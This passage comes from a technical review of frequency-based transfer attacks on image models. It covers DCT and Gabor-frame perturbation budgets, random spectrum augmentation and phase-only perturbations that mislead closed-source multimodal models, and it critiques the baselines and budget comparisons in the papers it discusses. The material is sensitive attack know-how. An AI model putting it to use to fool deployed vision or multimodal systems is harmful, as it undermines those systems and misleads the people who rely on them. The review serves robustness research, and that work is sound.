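The comparison may understate how well PCA can work. Liu and colleagues kept 9,024 components from the gradients of 9,000 images. If each image supplied one gradient, at most 9,000 components can contain any variation, so PCA discarded none of it, and the attack searched the span of all the gradients, including their noise. A few hundred leading components might have worked better.

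The study also has no low-frequency DCT version, although that would need neither a reference model nor extra images. The decoder produces its output by enlarging a coarse grid in four stages, so its directions could be mostly smooth. A DCT control would show how much the learned directions help beyond being smooth. The learned directions also guarantee less than a DCT basis would, because the attack adds many decoder outputs together and their sum need not be something the decoder could produce.

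### Random changes to the spectrum

The main danger in a transfer attack is that the perturbation overfits to the surrogate, the model it was computed on, by exploiting quirks that the target doesn't share. One remedy is to change the image's spectrum at random during the attack. Long, Zhang and colleagues introduced a well-known version, frequency domain model augmentation, in 2022. The attack takes the DCT of the current image, multiplies the coefficients by random factors, converts the result back to pixels and computes the surrogate's gradient at that image. It repeats this with several sets of factors within each step and averages the gradients.

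A linear model shows why this resembles attacking several models. Let T be the operation that multiplies each coefficient by its factor. Then

w · (Tx) = (Tw) · x,

so changing the spectrum of the image has the same effect as changing the spectrum of the model's gradient. In the earlier four-pattern example, w has the coefficients (2, 2, 0, 2). The random factors (1.2, 0.8, 1.1, 0.9) simulate a model with the coefficients (2.4, 1.6, 0, 1.8), which relies more on overall brightness and less on the other patterns.

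In this example, a coefficient of zero stays zero, so the method can't simulate a linear model that uses a pattern the surrogate doesn't use. If the factors average 1, the average gradient of a linear model is still w, so any benefit must come from the network's nonlinearity, which gives it a different gradient at each altered image.

Studies of multimodal models, which process images and text, have found frequency methods useful but rarely decisive. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Yuan, Mao and colleagues, 2026) adds two frequency operations to an existing transfer attack. One weakens the high frequencies in the surrogate's gradient. The other compares images by how quickly the surrogate's internal features vary from one patch to the next. Each operation improved transfer modestly on most of the commercial systems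 tested, but the attack was already fairly strong without them. An older attack with random spectrum changes almost never worked on those systems, but this is weak evidence against spectrum changes in particular, because three other older attacks did no better.

In *Forbid Your Attention*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested whether adversarial perturbations work mainly by changing an image's Fourier phases or its magnitudes. They combined the phases of finished adversarial images with the magnitudes of the originals, then did the reverse. Images with only the phases altered misled multimodal models almost as well as the full perturbations, while those with only the magnitudes altered did much worse. A small perturbation with random phases splits its energy about equally between the two kinds of change, so the phase changes probably did not work better just because they were larger. Searching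 over phases might therefore help an attacker, but the map from phases to images is nonlinear and lacks the guarantees of a basis.

### A budget shaped by a Gabor frame

Random spectrum changes affect only how the attack computes its gradient. Kouni and colleagues change the set of allowed perturbations instead, using a frame of windowed waves. They argue that existing frequency attacks insert a transform into the gradient calculation without stating which problem the attack then solves. Their own problem is to maximise the loss subject to

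δᵀMδ ≤ ε², where M = Ψ\*DΨ.

Here Ψ multiplies the perturbation by every pattern of the frame, Ψ\* is its conjugate transpose, and the diagonal matrix D holds one weight per pattern. The weight of pattern i is

dᵢ = 1 / (τ + |Σⱼ ψᵢ · ψⱼ| / (N − 1)),

where the sum runs over all N patterns and τ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The allowed set is an ellipsoid whose axes are the eigenvectors of M. If an axis has eigenvalue μ, a perturbation along it can be up to ε/√μ long.

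Each step moves in the direction M⁻¹g, where g is the gradient, scaled so that every step has the same size in the weighted norm. This is the steepest direction when the norm measures size, and it favours axes that use up little of the budget. If the result lies outside the ellipsoid, the attack replaces it with the nearest point inside, which Kouni and colleagues prove to be

(I + 2λM)⁻¹δ.

This divides the perturbation's component along an axis with eigenvalue μ by 1 + 2λμ. The formula is in closed form except for λ, which the attack finds by bisection. Exactly one value of λ puts the result on the surface, because the weighted size falls steadily as λ rises.

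For example, the earlier ellipsoid gives slow patterns weight 1 and fast ones weight 4. If a step makes both the slow and fast coefficients 1, the weighted sum is 5, which exceeds the limit of 1. Setting λ ≈ 0.22 brings the sum down to the limit by reducing the slow coefficient to 0.69 and the fast one to 0.36. Scaling both equally would have reduced each to 0.45.

Kouni and colleagues compared the attack with AutoAttack, a standard combination of attacks for testing whether a known model can be fooled, and with F-PGD, which masks Fourier coefficients when it computes gradients. They computed perturbations on each of several models and tested them on the others. "Defended" models come from RobustBench, a public collection of models built to resist attacks. The average transfer success was:

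| Attack | ImageNet, ordinary | ImageNet, defended | CIFAR-100, ordinary | CIFAR-100, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gabor frame | 74.5% | 63.4% | 96.5% | 85.1% |
| AutoAttack | 33.6% | 30.9% | 90.1% | 44.4% |
| F-PGD | 32.8% | 32.1% | 74.2% | 46.0% |

The two rival attacks had an L∞ budget of 4/255 on ImageNet and 8/255 on CIFAR-100. The Gabor attack and AutoAttack did about equally well on the models used to compute the perturbations. The large differences appear only when the perturbations are transferred to other models, and Kouni and colleagues attribute them to frequency sensitivities that different models share.

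### Are the budgets comparable?

An ellipsoid and an L∞ budget have different shapes, so comparing them requires a definition of equal size. Kouni and colleagues set their ε so that the two sets have the same volume. A perturbation in the ellipsoid can still change single pixels by more than 4/255 where the ellipsoid's shape permits.

The simplest case shows what equal volume means. If all the weights were equal and the frame were tight, meaning that its two frame bounds were equal, M would be a multiple of the identity and the ellipsoid would be an ordinary L2 ball. In n dimensions, the ball with the same volume as an L∞ budget of ε has a radius of about

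ε · √(2n/(πe)).

For a 224 by 224 colour image and ε = 4/255, this length is 2.95. A perturbation of that length could change every pixel value by about 2 grey levels, or it could change only a few pixels and take them from black to white. The L∞ budget allows a length of up to 6.1, which is reached only when every pixel value changes by the full 4 levels.

Neither the L∞ set nor the L2 ball is clearly better for an attacker. On a linear model whose slopes w are normally distributed, the best L∞ perturbation changes the score by 4.9‖w‖, while the best perturbation in an L2 ball of radius 2.95 changes it by only 2.95‖w‖. If a few pixels have most of the slope, the L2 ball is better. An attack with a plain L2 budget of 2.95 might therefore transfer better or worse than AutoAttack, and only an experiment could show which. Kouni and colleagues report no attack with an L2 budget in the main results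 or the appendix, so the gain could come from replacing the L∞ budget with a rounder one, and the Gabor patterns might contribute little.

The actual ellipsoid is probably far from a ball. On ImageNet, the published settings place the frame's frequencies 112 steps apart on rows of 224 pixels, which leaves only two frequencies, zero (a flat wave) and the fastest alternation between neighbouring pixels. The settings for CIFAR-100 also leave two. The window is a smooth bump as wide as the image, so almost all its energy is in the flat wave and the slowest one. Multiplying the window by the alternation moves this energy to the fastest waves. If the experiments used these settings as written, the frame would barely measure the frequencies between the slowest and fastest waves, and the weighted norm would hardly limit them.

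At equal volume, any ellipsoid that is not a ball has at least one axis longer than 2.95, and a very uneven one has some much longer axes. The Gabor attack's perturbations may therefore have been larger than those of its rivals, mostly at middle frequencies. Kouni and colleagues report neither the L2 length of the perturbations nor their largest pixel change.

A second set of results, with all budgets doubled, suggests the same thing. AutoAttack's transfer between ordinary ImageNet models rose from 33.6% to 44.0%, and F-PGD's from 32.8% to 42.7%. The Gabor attack's rose only from 74.5% to 75.4%, and on defended CIFAR-100 models it fell from 85.1% to 83.8%. Since the Gabor attack gained almost nothing from twice the budget, the original budget probably wasn't limiting it. However, its example images have slightly better SSIM scores than those from its rivals, which would be surprising if its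 perturbations were enormous, though a few examples are weak evidence about the average.

The choice of baselines also favours the new attack. Kouni and colleagues compared it with AutoAttack, which searches for any perturbation that fools the model used to compute it and does nothing to encourage transfer. They did not compare it with methods designed for transfer, such as random spectrum changes.

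The first control to add would be an L2 attack with a radius of 2.95 and the same 20 steps. A second would keep the lengths of the ellipsoid's axes but point them in random directions, as Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues did when they replaced the DCT with a random basis. The ellipsoid's volume and uneven shape would stay the same, but its axes would have no connection to frequency. If the Gabor version still transferred better at the same measured L2 length, the improvement could be attributed to the frame.
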